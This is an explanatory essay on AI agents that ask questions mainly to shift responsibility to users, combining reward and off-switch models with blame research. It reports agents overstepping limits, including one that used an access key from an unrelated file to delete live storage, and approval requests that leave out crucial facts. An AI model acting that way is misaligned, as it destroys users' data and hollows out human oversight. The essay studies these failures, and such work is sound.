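# When AI agents ask questions to shift responsibility

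## What it means for an agent's question to shift responsibility

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task for someone. Anthropic, which develops the model Claude, describes this work as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, and adjusts until it finishes or needs input from a person. An agent's mistakes can go beyond a wrong answer to paying the wrong invoice or deleting the wrong file, so agents sometimes ask the user before acting. Often the agent needs the answer, but asking also shifts some responsibility to the user, because a person who says yes has taken part in the decision. Some questions may do little besides shift responsibility. That would matter because companies rely on human approval as a safeguard, and approval is a weak safeguard when the person doesn't know what they are approving.

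Take a company that has an agent move its customer database to a new server. Partway through, the agent finds a folder of old backups, the newest of them two years old. The instructions do not mention them. They fill most of the disk that the new database needs, and nobody can undo a deletion. The agent could put any of these questions to the engineer who gave it the job:

- "Does a contract or an audit oblige you to keep these backups?"
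- "Keeping the backups means a bigger disk, at about $200 a month. Do you want to pay for that?"
- "Shall I proceed?"

### Informative, authority and defensive questions

The question about contracts is an *informative question* because its possible answers would lead the agent to act differently, and better. The agent keeps the files if an auditor needs them until next year and deletes them if nobody needs them. Without the answer, it would do the same thing in both cases and be wrong in one.

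The definition has two conditions that are easy to miss. The agent must be unable to find the answer for itself. The server's own configuration shows whether a nightly job still reads the folder, and an agent that asks the engineer about it has only saved itself a search. Anthropic draws the line in much the same place, between gaps that an agent can fill by research and matters of preference or intent that only the user can settle. The user must also know the answer. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, asking users for facts they may not know uses up the exchange and leaves the agent no wiser. An engineer who joined last month may never have heard of the audit. (Whether a useful answer is worth the interruption is a further matter, of cost.)

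The question about the $200 is an *authority question*. The agent asks because the decision belongs to the user, whether or not the answer is in doubt. Even if it has seen the engineer turn down every such expense for a year, it can still be right to ask, because the money is the company's. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes an expense-management agent that notices a company is overspending on software subscriptions. The company would probably want a person to approve the cancellations first.

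*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how well AI assistants support users' control over their own lives, draws on the philosophical idea of "sourcehood", the extent to which a person is the ultimate source of their own actions. In one group of tests, a user asks the model to make an important life decision and says they will act on the reply. In early trials the models handed the decision back so consistently that the designers had to add arguments for why the model should decide, such as the user's stress. So the models did treat some decisions as the user's own, at least ones as large as quitting a job, though a decision about a folder of backups is less obviously the user's.

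"Shall I proceed?", asked without further detail, is a *defensive question*, one whose main effect is to move responsibility for the outcome to the person who answers. The engineer does not know that the backups exist, so the agent learns nothing about them from a yes. The engineer wants the migration finished and types "yes", and the agent does what it would have done anyway, except that the log now records a human's consent. A question can be defensive even if the agent did not intend this effect.

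The same three words become a real authority question when they follow "This folder holds the only copies of your 2023 orders, and I cannot undo the deletion". If they remind the engineer of the audit, they are also an informative question. A question can be of more than one kind, and most real ones probably are. Every authority question shifts some responsibility, which is part of the point of leaving a decision with its owner, so a shift alone does not make a question defensive. A question is defensive when it shifts responsibility but does little to give the agent a fact it lacked or the user a choice they were in a position to make.

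Two more terms overlap with these. In an *approval request*, the agent asks the user to permit a specific action it has proposed. In an *escalation*, the agent hands a decision to a human instead of making it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* distinguishes escalation from clarification, in which the agent seeks information but keeps control. The agent that asks about contracts is seeking clarification because it still decides about the backups itself, while the agent that asks about the $200 has escalated. "Shall I proceed?" has the form of an escalation, but the engineer receives the decision without the information needed to make it.

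A question can come from the model or from its *harness*, the software around the model that carries its instructions and guardrails. The harness can force a question that the model would have skipped. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can read files freely by default but must ask before it changes code or systems. Users can loosen that rule, and Fortune (2026) reported that some programmers prefer to let the agent decide more on its own, partly because it saves time. A forced "Allow this command?" can shift responsibility just as other questions can, but it reflects the choices of the people who designed the product. Only questions that the model could have left out are evidence of what the model tends to do.

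### A deletion that the user let through

A real case from February 2026 resembles the database example. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, by Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata), describes how Claude Code destroyed the system behind the DataTalks.Club course platform. Grigorev was using Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what exists. The state file was on an old computer, so Terraform treated the infrastructure as missing and started to build it again.

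Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the old Terraform folder across. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with one that listed the live system. It then said it would run Terraform's destroy command because that would be cleaner than removing items individually. This "looked logical" to Grigorev, and the command ran. It deleted the production database, including two and a half years of coursework, and the automated snapshots. Amazon's support staff restored the data about a day later, and Grigorev described the incident as "my fault".

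The agent's announcement worked much as "Shall I proceed?" would have, although it wasn't a question. Silence served as consent, and the announcement left out the crucial fact that the state file now covered the live platform. An informative question would have been, "This file also lists the course database. Should I destroy that too?" Nothing in the account suggests that the agent was trying to avoid blame. More likely, it hadn't noticed that the state file had changed. Grigorev still took the blame, which is why a defensive question is defined by its effect, whatever the motive.

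The agent had done better earlier in the same project, when it advised Grigorev to keep the new website's infrastructure separate from the old. Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. This turned out to be a bad decision, but he made it knowing the reasons for the agent's advice.

### How models learn to ask

A doctor who orders a needless scan for fear of a lawsuit is acting defensively, to protect a career. An AI agent has no licence to lose, so calling its questions "defensive" requires a different justification, and the possible justifications depend on how developers make these models.

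Developers first train a model to predict the next words in a large body of human writing. After this stage alone, called *pre-training*, a model tends to reproduce the patterns in that writing, including harmful ones. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the usual remedy, reinforcement learning with human feedback. People rank several of the model's outputs. In the standard version, a second model learns from the rankings to predict what people prefer, and the developer then adjusts the first model so that the second scores its outputs higher. With agents, the score can also come from an automatic check, such as whether the migrated database passes its tests. Both kinds of score are called a *reward*, and training makes the behaviour that led to a high reward more likely.

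Training can produce habits that nobody intended. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes datasets that reward a confident guess over an admission of uncertainty, and models that find loopholes to earn a high score without doing what the developer intended.

Whether a model is rewarded for asking needless questions depends a good deal on how its questions are scored. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) had annotators answer the model's clarifying question and then judge it by the final output it led to. If a question and a direct answer did equally well, the direct answer won. "Shall I proceed?" earns nothing under that rule, because the reply doesn't change the result. A rater who saw only the question might well prefer it because it seemed courteous.

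### What "defensive" can mean for an AI

An agent may ask questions to shift responsibility because training has penalised unapproved mistakes more than approved ones. If an agent deletes a company's backups and the company fails its audit, a grader might penalise the agent less when an engineer had typed "yes" first. Training would then strengthen the agent's habit of getting approval, whether or not the engineer had thought about the decision.

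Such grading would come naturally to people. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, the document that sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, generally holds uninstructed behaviour to a higher standard than instructed behaviour. Its comparison is with a financial adviser, who is more culpable for moving a client's funds into bad investments spontaneously than for doing so on the client's instructions. That is a sensible rule when the client understood the instruction. A grader who applied it to a bare yes would be paying for empty questions. (The same document counts needless check-ins as a fault, so the flaw need not be present in Anthropic's own training.)

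If the reward explanation is right, the agent should ask most often before the types of action that graders punished, such as deletions and payments, and it should ask even when the user has nothing useful to add. It should ask less often if the developer retrains it with equal penalties for mistakes whether or not the user approved the action. Telling the agent who will be blamed should make little difference, unless its training included such prompts.

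On the imitation reading, the model may ask for confirmation simply because professionals often write "please confirm before I go ahead" in the human text it learned from, so no penalty is needed to explain the question. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the general theory in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They collect examples of behaviour that is hard to explain as a product of reward, such as a Claude model running a vending business that told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. They are unsure how complete the theory is, and their evidence does not concern asking questions.

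On this reading, an agent's questions should resemble those of the people it imitates, both in wording and in when they are asked. Given the same facts, an agent playing a bank's compliance officer should ask more questions than one playing a start-up's only engineer. A model that has only been pre-trained should already show some of this habit when prompted to play an assistant.

Self-protective habits might also spread from one domain to another. Anthropic worries that a Claude trained always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when that does not serve the person, might generalise to being an entity that cares more about "covering myself" than about the person's needs. Such a model might start asking defensive questions in database work, which its training never covered.

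The reward and imitation readings don't require an intention, but the blame reading requires something like one, because the agent must work out who will be held responsible and ask so that it will be someone else. This can be tested by keeping the task, the facts and the stakes fixed and changing only who answers for the outcome. If the agent is reasoning about blame, it should ask less when told that the engineer has already accepted all liability, and ask more, favouring questions that leave a record, when told that it will bear the blame itself. A good imitation of a blame-averse professional would react in the same way, so the test can count against the reward reading but cannot cleanly separate imitation from reasoning about blame. No published study appears to have isolated blame as the cause of an agent's question.

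*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) offers related evidence from 800 agents that played a risky foraging game in pairs. Each partner chose a position, with larger rewards and more danger further out, and the midpoint of the two choices determined the outcome for both. Each agent then divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner. The agents claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, as people do, but the gap was 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.081 among 764 people in the same game. After controlling for the distance between the partners' choices, the researchers found no detectable link between this bias and how much weight an agent gave its partner's outcome.

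That looks like a faint copy of a human habit, which fits the imitation reading. It is also weak evidence against the blame reading, since the agents' judgments about blame did not seem to influence their choices. The evidence is weak because the game gave the agents no chance to ask questions, and because all 800 ran on a single 2024 model, Llama-3.3-70B.

### Acting on a guess

Even if defensive questions are a nuisance, an incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, is a reason to doubt that agents should just ask less. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's test environment in April 2026 when it hit a problem with its credentials. It chose to fix the problem by deleting a block of cloud storage, using an access key it had found in an unrelated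 file. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live database, which was on that storage, and the backups, which were close by. Customers lost reservations, though the hosting company later restored the data.

The agent should have asked an informative question (does anything live depend on this storage?) and an authority question (may I use this key, which nobody gave me for this purpose?). It asked neither. Afterwards it wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying", which describes the failure well but is poor evidence of its cause. Live Science cautions that such a confession is text generated from patterns in training data and from the conversation. Okada and colleagues also warn against relying on agents' self-reports for oversight. The same caution applies to an agent's explanation of why it asked a question.

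Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, looked for overreach more systematically. They put ten models through simulated dilemmas in programming, healthcare, cybersecurity and finance, where half of the available actions were acceptable and half were harmful. Most of the models went wrong in more than 65% of cases. The researchers had each story rewritten until its conflict was sharp, so those rates describe hard cases and not ordinary work. Still, the pressure to finish a job can evidently push an agent to go further than it should.

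*Act or Escalate?* (2026) describes both failures. An agent that does not escalate when it is uncertain or wrong spreads errors at scale, and one that always escalates never reduces the human workload it was meant to replace. Counting an agent's questions cannot show which failure it is closer to. Training the migration agent to interrupt less would remove "Shall I proceed?", but it could just as easily remove the question about the audit.

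## Theory: when a question is worth asking, and when it only protects the asker

An answer is useful to an agent only if it could change what the agent does. In the 1960s decision theorists quantified this idea as the *value of information*, which is how much learning an answer is expected to improve a decision, before accounting for the drawbacks of asking. By this measure, "Shall I proceed?" is usually worth nothing. Adding one assumption about how trainers penalise mistakes is enough to explain why an agent might still ask it.

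### The value of an answer

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the idea to AI agents. Write $\theta$ for the facts the agent is unsure about, $b(\theta)$ for the probability it gives to each possibility, and $U(\theta, x)$ for how well action $x$ would turn out if $\theta$ were true. An agent that acts now should take the action with the highest expected utility, which is worth

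$$V(b) = \max_x \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta, x).$$

If the agent asks a question $Q$ before acting, each possible answer $y$ changes its probabilities from $b$ to $b_y$, and perhaps its best action too. The value of the question is the average worth of acting after the answer, minus the worth of acting now:

$$\text{VoI}(Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b).$$

Suppose the agent migrating the database thinks there is a 10% chance that someone still needs the old backups. Deleting backups that someone needs is a loss of 100, keeping backups that nobody needs is a loss of 20, and the right choice has no loss. The expected loss is 10 for deleting and 18 for keeping, so if the agent must act now, it should delete. If the engineer is certain to know about any contract or audit that requires the backups, the agent can ask whether there is one and then make the right choice. This removes the expected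 loss of 10, so the question is worth 10. Asking "Shall I proceed?" is worth 0, because the engineer says yes whatever the facts are and the answer doesn't change the agent's probabilities.

Dong and colleagues then subtract a penalty $c$ for taking the user's attention. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, $\text{VoI}(Q) - c$, and acts once no question has a positive net value. If $c$ is 2, the question about contracts has a net value of 8 and "Shall I proceed?" has a net value of −2.

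The researchers get the probabilities by prompting the language model to estimate how likely each possibility is, how the user would answer in each case, and how its estimates would then change. They tested this on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. A correct guess about an animal earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis earned 10, so the agent asked more questions about illnesses, although the penalty per question was the same. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse when the penalty was very high. In one set of guessing games with a penalty of 0.20 per question, an agent that never asked scored 0 and theirs scored −0.96. The formula depends on accurate probabilities, and the models' probabilities were less reliable for illnesses than for animals.

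Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a single fixed penalty per question is also crude. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) uses a measure of attention that counts every question and gives more weight to those that are hard to read or not worth asking. In customer service tasks, limiting agents to between one and three questions lowered this measure by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the reward that agents earned with unlimited questions. Many of the extra questions evidently added little, though some helped.

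*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that lacks a fact and can search old records for it, ask a person, or get on with work that doesn't depend on it. The model assigns separate penalties for interrupting the person, for the time they spend answering, and for the delay to the task. An agent with other work to do can do better by asking sooner, because the person can answer while the agent works, whereas a search would take the agent away from that work. In one numerical example, adding one unit of work changes the agent's best first step from searching to asking, and raises the chance that a person ends up answering from 50% to 75%. So it is a little too strict to count a question as informative only when the agent could not have found the answer itself. The model assumes that the person's answers are correct.

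### The escalation threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju reduce the problem to one choice in *Act or Escalate?*. The agent has a decision in mind and a probability $p$ of being right. Acting on a wrong decision costs $c_w$, and handing the decision to a human costs $c_l$ in the human's time. Acting therefore costs $(1-p)\,c_w$ on average, and escalating costs $c_l$. The agent should escalate when $c_l$ is the smaller of the two, which is when

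$$p < 1 - \frac{c_l}{c_w}.$$

This threshold is optimal because acting and asking have the same expected loss there, and moving it in either direction would send some decisions to the worse option. If an error is 4 times as bad as asking, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure. In the database example, where an error has a loss of 100 and asking has a loss of 2, the threshold is 98%.

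An agent can apply this rule faithfully and still ask too much, because it may misjudge its own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the agent's confidence, in either direction, raises the expected cost. Suppose an agent is really right 99% of the time about deletions but puts the figure at 95%. It will ask every time, spending 2 to avoid an expected loss of 1. An engineer who watched it do this might well suspect it of covering itself, when it is only underconfident. (Real models' thresholds vary a great deal, which is another reason not to read a motive into a high rate of asking.)

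The rule also leaves out the possibility that the human is wrong. The only cost of escalating is $c_l$, because DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define the right answer as whatever the human prefers. This is reasonable for many questions of authority, such as whether a bigger disk is worth the money, which is largely up to the engineer. It is less reasonable for questions of fact. One of their own test tasks is to predict whether a hotel guest will cancel, and a hotel manager could easily get that wrong.

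### A question that pays only the agent

Dropping this assumption lets us say when a question is defensive. The following illustration uses made-up numbers and is not a published result.

Let $q$ be the probability that the outcome is still wrong after the agent has asked. Acting alone costs $(1-p)\,c_w$ on average, as before. Asking now costs $c_l + q\,c_w$, because the interruption does not rule out an error. Asking lowers the total cost when

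$$(1 - p - q)\,c_w > c_l.$$

The agent's own penalties may be different. Suppose that in training it receives the full penalty $c_w$ for an error it made alone, but only a share $s$ of that penalty if the user approved the action. Suppose also that it bears only a share $a$ of the cost of asking, because the user supplies most of the time and attention. The agent then gains by asking when

$$(1 - p - sq)\,c_w > a\,c_l.$$

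If $s$ and $a$ are both 1, the two conditions are the same, and the agent asks exactly when asking is worthwhile. If they are smaller, some questions meet the agent's condition but not the general one. Those questions are defensive.

In the database example, suppose an error carries a loss of 100, a question carries a loss of 2, and the agent is 90% sure that it should delete the backups. Let $s$ be 0.2 and $a$ be 0.5. An engineer who knows about the audit almost always answers correctly, so $q$ is 0.01. An engineer who joined last month knows no more than the agent, so $q$ is 0.1.

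| Expected cost | Engineer knows about the audit | Engineer knows no more than the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Total, if the agent acts alone | 10 | 10 |
| Total, if the agent asks | 3 | 12 |
| Agent's penalty, if it acts alone | 10 | 10 |
| Agent's penalty, if it asks | 1.2 | 3 |

Asking the informed engineer is clearly worthwhile. Asking the new engineer makes the overall outcome slightly worse, because it adds an interruption and prevents no errors, but it still cuts the agent's own expected penalty from 10 to 3. These penalties therefore give the agent nearly as much reason to ask the new engineer as the informed one.

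The simple escalation threshold does not distinguish these cases either. The agent is 90% sure and the threshold is 98%, so under this rule it should ask both engineers. An agent trained to follow the rule perfectly would still ask the useless question.

In this example, the discount on approved errors matters much more than the reduced penalty for asking. If the agent bore the full penalty for approved errors, its loss from asking the new engineer would be 11, and it would not ask. If it bore the full penalty for asking but kept the discount on approved errors, its loss would be 4, and it would ask. Even a small discount is enough, since any $s$ below 0.9 makes the useless question attractive when $a$ is 0.5.

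The same discount could explain why a defensive question is so short. Suppose the agent can lower $q$ from 0.1 to 0.01 by explaining the folder's contents, so that the new engineer thinks to check with the finance department. This reduces the expected loss from errors by 9, but it reduces the agent's own expected penalty by only 1.8. If explaining took effort equivalent to a penalty of 2, the agent would leave out the explanation and ask "Shall I proceed?"

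Penalising approved and unapproved errors equally works better here than raising the penalty for every question, because it deters only the useless question. To deter that question, the penalty per question would have to exceed 8, which is four times the actual loss from asking. An agent that was 92% sure would then also stop asking the informed engineer, although asking would cut the expected total loss from 8 to 3.

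Equal penalties also have a drawback. Sometimes a user understands the risk and takes it anyway, as Grigorev did when he overruled Claude Code's advice to keep his two websites' infrastructure separate. Penalising the agent in full for that makes little sense. It would also give the agent a reason to avoid asking whenever it thought the user would choose badly, including about things that are the user's to decide. A better grader would reduce the penalty only if the agent had given the user what they needed to make the decision.

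None of these formulas handles authority questions well, because they count only errors and interruptions. If the agent is 99% sure that the engineer would refuse to pay for a bigger disk, then under the threshold rule it shouldn't ask, even though the choice is the engineer's. One could add a penalty for making someone else's decision, but somebody would have to choose its size without help from the formula.

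### Why deferring pays in the off-switch game

A well-known argument in AI safety implies that an agent with the right aims will want to consult people. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can carry out its plan, switch itself off, or tell the human the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it continue or switches it off. The plan is worth $U$ to the human, where $U$ may be negative, and switching off is worth 0.

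A rational human approves the plan only if $U$ is at least 0, so the robot can infer from approval that the plan is good and from refusal that stopping is better. Waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that information never has a negative expected value.

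*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats an example of Stuart Russell's in which a robot, Rob, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves 60% of the time, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. The rest of the time Rob doesn't book, which is worth 0, so asking is worth 18 on average.

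The gain of 8 comes entirely from Alice refusing the right bookings. If she approved everything by reflex, asking would be worth 10, the same as booking without asking, or slightly less counting the interruption. If she approved a random 95% of Rob's proposals, asking would be worth 9.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the general point that a human whose choice doesn't depend on the plan's value is no more useful to the robot than a random event such as a lightning strike.

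They also work out what happens between these extremes. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human approves a plan worth $U$, and suppose that the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C),$$

where $\pi'$ is how steeply the chance of approval rises as the plan gets better, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The gain grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the human's ability to tell good plans from bad ones. Overrulings count against it, because a human who overrules at random does harm. If the human always says yes, the first term is zero, and so is the second when the robot already expected the plan to be good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless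 car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has a related proof that, if the human is only partly rational, the robot has a reason to defer only when it is uncertain.

Neth shows that a small chance of a misleading reply is enough to overturn the original result. Suppose Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, so that booking is worth 40 on average and asking is worth 40.5. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her reply misrepresents what she wants, Rob does better to book without asking. This is consistent with the theorem about information, because an agent that only learns Alice's answer can disregard it, whereas one that defers to her must obey. So a clarifying question that takes no time or effort can't be expected to make things worse, at least for an ideally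 rational agent, but an escalation that takes no time or effort can.

This suggests looking for defensive questions where a user approves everything. An agent that shares the user's aims learns nothing from such approvals, so it has no informational reason to keep asking. If it does keep asking, it may not have noticed that the user always approves, its harness may require the question, or it may be leaving a decision to the person it belongs to. If none of these applies, it becomes more plausible that the agent asks because it is penalized less for errors the user approved.

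### When the agent knows more than the user

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant, which isn't true of an engineer who hasn't seen the folder of backups. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) prove that if the human knows nothing useful that the agent doesn't, the agent can do as well as possible without ever asking. They also prove that if the agent can tell the human everything it has observed, it can do as well as possible by always asking. Both results assume that asking itself has no downside. A question that comes with a full explanation can therefore be worth asking when a bare request for approval is not.

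One of their examples resembles the database case. An agent has written code to delete some files and knows whether the code suits an old or a new operating system, but it can't tell the user which. Only the user knows which system the computer has. New code on the old system crashes the computer, while old code on the new system merely fails. If the agent always asks, the average payoff is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average payoff rises to 1.75, because the user can then infer from the question that the code is the dangerous kind.

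An agent's question can itself warn the user, provided that the agent doesn't ask about everything. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives an example in which the operator would miss the warning. A warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf, and its sensors have detected a broken bracket that the operator can't see. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the grab is dangerous, with a payoff of −840, and a 70% chance that it is safe, with a payoff of 430. The average is 49, so she would approve it. In Tong's game the robot can only go ahead or ask. Asking reduces the payoff by 100, and the robot expects her to say yes, so it goes ahead without asking and the shelf comes down. If the operator understood that the robot asks only when something is wrong, she would stop it when it asked.

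Tong's robot shares the operator's payoffs, so it has nothing to gain from a useless question. That would change if it received the discount from the database example. With $s$ at 0.2, the robot would lose 168 for an approved accident plus at most 100 for asking, compared with 840 for an unapproved accident. It would ask, and once the operator's approval was on record, it would pull down the shelf. If it also asked before safe grabs, she could no longer learn anything about the bracket from its questions. Defensive questions can thus make useful ones less effective, even if the person answering never tires of them.

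In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study agents that choose between acting and asking. They prove that, under certain conditions, if an agent gains by acting where it would otherwise have asked, the human is no worse off. This guarantee doesn't cover an agent that gains by asking more often, which could leave the human worse off unless the two share the same reward.

### Do real agents face these incentives?

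The theory shows that defensive questions would benefit an agent under certain penalties, but it can't show that any developer has set them. The values of 0.2 for $s$ and 0.5 for $a$ were not measured, and different kinds of training probably imply different values. An automatic check that fails a broken migration will do so whether or not an engineer typed "yes", which makes $s$ equal to 1. A person or model that reads the whole log could be more forgiving if it contains an approval.

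The law doesn't settle the matter either. Economists call the temptation to take less care when someone else bears the consequences *moral hazard*, and one remedy for human agents is to make them liable for their mistakes. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) leaves open whether AI agents or their providers face such liability, and notes that a human is always at the top of the chain and may have to answer for what the agent does. Even if a provider were liable, this would affect the agent's questions only through how the provider trained it or designed its harness.

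Researchers should therefore measure $s$, the share of the penalty that remains when the user has approved the mistake. They could give graders two logs of the same disastrous deletion, identical except that the engineer typed "yes" in one of them, and compare the penalties.

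## Experiments on blame: who is held responsible after a decision is handed over

Researchers have measured how much less people blame someone who handed a decision to somebody else, but they do not yet seem to have measured how much graders forgive an agent's mistake because the user approved it. Handing over a decision can reduce blame a lot, at least when the person who receives it knows what it involves. An engineer who types "yes" to "Shall I proceed?" does not know what is being approved, so the first question is whether such an answer should shift any responsibility at all.

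### What a "yes" makes the user responsible for

Philosophers usually hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they helped to cause it and understood the situation well enough. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) calls these the causal and epistemic conditions. The engineer meets the causal condition if the agent would have obeyed a "no", but does not meet the epistemic condition because they had never heard of the backups.

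People do have to answer for ignorance they could easily have cured, so the engineer may be responsible for not asking what the agent was about to do. But a careless yes is a smaller fault than knowingly destroying records that an auditor needs. How careless it was also depends on the question, and in the middle of a routine migration, "Shall I proceed?" gives no hint that anything but the migration is at stake. The agent had seen the folder and could have described it in a sentence. The engineer's yes therefore does little to reduce whatever responsibility lies with the agent or, since on most philosophical accounts only humans can be morally responsible, with the people who built and deployed it.

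Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Agentic AI*, question more broadly whether a traveller can really consent to an agent's choices when it plans the trip and picks the insurance and cancellation terms by a process too complex for the traveller to follow. Requiring people to understand that process is a rather high standard for consent. To consent to the deletion, the engineer only needs to know what is in the folder and that the deletion is final, not how the model works.

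### The moral crumple zone

Blame doesn't always follow these conditions. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studied accidents in which the public blamed a person who had limited control over an automated system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology.

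One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators wrongly concluded from other readings that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the car's own automatic braking was disabled. The local police chief nevertheless said early on that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

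Elish also describes a case in which blame fell on the manufacturer rather than the operators. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians had no way to see that anything was wrong, and by the time the press covered the story, months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. Operators seem more likely to be blamed when publicity comes quickly and when they appear to have had a chance to prevent the accident.

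An approval request gives the user that appearance, because the log shows that a person could have said no. Alexey Grigorev, who let Claude Code destroy his course platform, blamed himself without any pressure from the press. Elish picked her cases to illustrate an idea, so they are evidence that this happens, but not of how often.

### Questions that need asking even when the answer is predictable

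None of this counts against asking the engineer about the $200 a month. The agent may be able to predict the answer, but the engineer hasn't consented until they say yes. Someone who is sure that a neighbour would lend them a ladder still asks, because the ladder is the neighbour's, and the neighbour may want to set a condition or, for once, refuse.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* supports this. In it, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that the person who deploys an agent must answer for what it does, even without being at fault, because that person had a chance to take precautions beforehand. On this view, the engineer may have to account for the bigger bill whether or not the agent asked. The agent's question lets the engineer use the authority that ought to go with that responsibility.

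An agent could excuse endless interruptions by calling any question a matter of authority. Baum and colleagues also want to avoid this. In their example, the head of a research group has an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour. Having to approve each one would defeat the purpose of the agent, so she sets rules in advance, including when it must hand a decision back to her, and revises them after reviewing what it did. Similarly, an engineer tired of questions about small expenses could set a monthly limit below which the agent may spend freely. Above that limit, the agent should ask even if it is sure of the answer.

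Rules will not cover every case, and when they don't, the agent has to judge who should make the decision. That person may not be the user. If the old backups are financial records, the decision to destroy them may belong to the finance department. An engineer's approval, however well informed, would then be on record but would not give the agent valid permission.

### Handing over an unfair choice

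Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether people can escape punishment by leaving an unfair decision to someone else. Students in Zurich played for money in groups of four. Player A could divide 20 points equally, or choose an unfair split that gave 9 points each to A and B and 1 point each to the other two players. A could also leave the choice to B, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one of the other two players could give up a point to take away up to seven points from the rest of the group.

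When A chose the unfair split directly, A lost 4.27 points on average. When A delegated and B chose the unfair split, A lost only 1.31 points and B lost 3.96. On average, A ended up with 5.93 points after delegating, compared with 4.80 after choosing the fair split and 4.73 after choosing the unfair one. The share of A players who delegated was 17% when nobody could punish them and 56% when somebody could. In a version with ten rounds, delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, and the punishers did not become stricter with those who delegated.

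In this experiment, the equivalent of $s$ (the share of the penalty that an agent still bears for an approved mistake) is 1.31/4.27, or about 0.3. That is far below the 0.9 at which a useless question stopped being attractive in the database example. But B knew all the payoffs, chose freely and profited from the unfair split, whereas the engineer knew nothing about the backups.

Another version of the game is closer to an uninformed yes. A could either choose directly or leave the decision to a die, which had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. When the die chose that split, A lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 when A chose it directly, so about 64% of the penalty remained. Leaving the decision to something that exercised no judgement therefore shifted less blame, but still some. A reflexive yes is somewhat like a roll of the die, but people who read the log later may not realise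 it was reflexive.

Bartling and Fischbacher also propose a measure of responsibility, which predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal outcomes or on unkind intentions. It divides responsibility according to how much each person raised the probability of the bad outcome. Let $P_0$ be the probability before anyone acts and $P_1$ the probability after the first person's move. If both moves raised the probability and the bad outcome then happens, the shares are

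$$\text{first person: } \frac{P_1 - P_0}{1 - P_0}, \qquad \text{second person: } \frac{1 - P_1}{1 - P_0}.$$

This measure can be applied to approvals, here with invented numbers. Suppose an observer initially sees a 20% chance that the backups will be deleted. If the agent proposes the deletion to an engineer who approves half of such proposals, the probability rises to 50%. If the engineer then approves, the agent's share of the responsibility is 37.5% and the engineer's is 62.5%. If the engineer approves 95% of proposals, the agent's share is about 94%. By this measure, an agent cannot shed much responsibility by asking someone who nearly always says yes. The observer has to know about the habit, though, and can't learn of it from a log with a single approval.

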